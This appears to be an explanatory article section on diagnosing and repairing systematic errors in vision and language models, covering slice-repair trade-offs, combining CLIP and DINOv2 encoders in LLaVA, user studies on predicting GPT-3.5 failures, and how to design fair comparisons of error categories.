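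Engineers can also use influence to find the training images behind a spurious correlation. Wang and colleagues added a mark, such as a tag or a stripe, to every training X-ray from one age group and left the test X-rays unmarked. The network then did badly on that age group, and about 80% of the training images that most harmed its predictions for the group had the mark. An engineer could remove the mark from these images and retrain the network, but Wang and colleagues did not try this.

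### Does repairing one category harm others?

Repairing one category can make a model worse elsewhere, and the overall score may not show it. Suppose a repair reduces the errors on the 200 snow scenes from 60 to 20 but raises the errors on the other 9,800 images from 440 to 500. Worst-group accuracy improves a lot, but total errors rise from 500 to 520. The added errors are hard to find because they are spread over so many images. In another category with 200 images and an average error rate, the expected number of errors rises only from about 9 to about 10.

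The retrained networks in the keyword experiment showed this trade-off. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst group rose by 28.1 points, while average accuracy fell by 5.2. That may be worthwhile for a medical classifier that misses untreated patients, but not for an app that sorts holiday photographs.

Repairing one weakness can also leave related ones in place. *SafeFix* (2025) describes using generated images to repair a network that did badly on CelebA faces with red hair, brown skin or a sad expression. Adding images that combined all three attributes reduced the number of error slices from 10 to 4, while adding only sad faces reduced it to 7.

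Overall accuracy was a poor guide to this difference. Adding 10,000 sad faces alone raised it from 90.68% to 91.76%, one of the best results in the comparison. But accuracy on sad faces was still only 90.66%, apparently because the network kept making mistakes about hair color. *SafeFix* warns that repairing a single slice can introduce new biases. The number of error slices can't rule this out, since a drop from 10 to 7 could mean that five slices disappeared and two new ones appeared. A team should therefore compare the error rate of every old category before and after a repair, then rerun the search to look for new ones.

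### Faults in a shared encoder

An engineer can't always fix a failure by retraining the part that causes it. Suppose someone repairs CLIP's text encoder so that it clearly separates "a few books" from "many books". Image generators that rely on the encoder, as many did in 2023, were trained on the old embeddings, so they wouldn't have learned to use the new difference. Changing the encoder might even worsen the images for prompts that used to work.

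Tong and colleagues argue that repairing CLIP would not be enough, because most of the models built on it would need retraining. They recommend testing shared components more strictly before release, since one fault can produce the same errors in many products. They also suggest fine-tuning models on the failures that MultiMon finds, but they haven't tested this.

A developer can instead keep the faulty encoder and add another. *Eyes Wide Shut?* tested this by adding DINOv2 to LLaVA, which normally uses only CLIP's image encoder. The simpler version combined the two encoders' features in a weighted sum.

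| Share of DINOv2 | MMVP pairs answered correctly | Score for following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.5% | 81.8 |
| 25% | 7.9% | 79.4 |
| 50% | 12.0% | 78.6 |
| 75% | 18.7% | 75.8 |
| 100% | 13.4% | 68.5 |

Increasing the proportion of DINOv2 features relative to CLIP features made LLaVA better at recognizing visual details, up to a point, but worse at following instructions. Instruction following probably got worse because CLIP was trained on captioned images, so its features are easier to connect to language.

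To avoid this trade-off, the researchers kept the two sets of features separate and alternated them in the input to the language model. LLaVA then answered 16.7% of the pairs correctly, and its instruction score rose slightly to 82.8. This method requires running a second encoder and doubles the number of image tokens, the units in which the language model receives the picture, from 256 to 512. The extra tokens alone don't explain the gain, because a version with CLIP at higher resolution used 576 tokens and answered only 6.0% of the pairs correctly.

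The benefit was much smaller for the newer LLaVA-1.5. Its score rose from 24.7% to 28.0%, which is five more pairs out of 150 and still close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its instruction score fell from 84.7 to 82.7.

MMVP also favors DINOv2, because the researchers used DINOv2 to select the image pairs. A test on failures found in another way would be fairer. The bias is somewhat less of a concern because other encoders trained only on images brought similar improvements on visual details, and results on two general benchmarks stayed about the same.

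### Teaching people where a model fails

When nobody can repair the model, its users can still learn where not to trust it. Stringham and colleagues tested this with 20 people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends. The participants said whether they would use GPT-3.5 to answer each of 20 multiple-choice questions. They then learned automatically generated descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and went through the same questions again.

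After the training, 18 of the 20 participants were better at predicting when the model would fail. The improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.0009) and large, at 0.88 standard deviations. But some participants were still right only a quarter of the time, and the effect varied greatly by subject.

| Subject of the question | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
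| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| No matching description | 0% | 63% |
| High school computer science | 33% | 33% |
| High school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

In the subjects where accuracy fell, participants seem to have applied descriptions to the wrong questions. Clear category boundaries are therefore even more important in a taxonomy for users than in one for engineers.

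All the participants received the training, so the study can't separate the effect of the training from the effect of seeing the questions a second time. The rise from 0% to 63% on questions that matched no description may have occurred because participants concluded that the model was safe to use wherever no warning applied, or because they changed how they answered on the second try. The results also may not apply to the general public. In a pilot study with six paid online workers, the researchers were confident that only two had understood the task, even after rewriting the instructions.

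An earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues used the same descriptions and found no benefit. It measured team accuracy, the share of questions that a person answers correctly with the model's help. To see how the two measures differ, suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and a user initially trusts every answer. After training, the user distrusts 30 answers, of which 20 are wrong and 10 are right.

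| | Before training | After, if the user knows little | After, if the user knows a lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments about the model | 70 | 80 | 80 |
| User's own correct answers to the 30 questions | – | 9 | 24 |
| Team accuracy | 70% | 69% | 84% |

Users may learn the same thing about when a model fails, but only those who can answer the questions on their own get better results. Team accuracy is the right measure if people have to answer on the spot. How well they predict the model's failures is more relevant if they can ask an expert or leave the question unanswered. A study that reports both measures can show whether the training failed or users lacked an alternative to the model.

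The taxonomy also has to be short enough to remember and still cover many errors. On the school math problems of Stringham and colleagues, GPT-4o's one known failure pattern accounted for only 11.2% of its errors, so even a user who always recognized it would get no warning about the rest. The five patterns for GPT-3.5 Turbo covered 37.6% of its errors. *HiBug2* found 1,086 error slices for a single bear classifier, which is too many to teach users.

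### A fair test of the categories

To test whether named categories are worth the effort, a team should train several versions of a model that differ only in how the team chose the extra data. Suppose the budget allows for 500 labeled images from the named categories. The table lists the versions to compare with the one trained on those images.

| Images added in the other version | What it means if the named categories do better |
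|---|---|
| None | Additional data helps |
| 500 random images | Choosing the images helps |
| 500 images with the lowest confidence | Categories help more than choosing difficult images one by one |
| 500 images from unnamed groups of errors | The names themselves help |

The versions should use the same training method, the same number of attempts to find good settings, and several random seeds. The test images must not be used to find the categories or choose the data.

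The comparison should also give both versions equal effort. If finding and checking the categories takes ten hours, and a person can label 200 images an hour, the version that uses random images should get 2,000 extra images. Using the categories may still work better, but a comparison with equal numbers of images would overstate the advantage.

The test set also has to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in a category's error rate from 30% to 25%, a team needs about 1,250 test images from that category for each version of the model. If 2% of all images show snow, the team has to search about 62,500 images to find 1,250 with snow. Testing all versions on the same images reduces the number needed, because the team can compare the versions image by image.

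To test the categories with users, the team should randomly assign people to two equal groups. One group learns the named categories, and the other spends the same time looking at individual right and wrong model answers. Both groups then work on new questions, and the team measures how well they predict the model's failures and how many questions they answer correctly.
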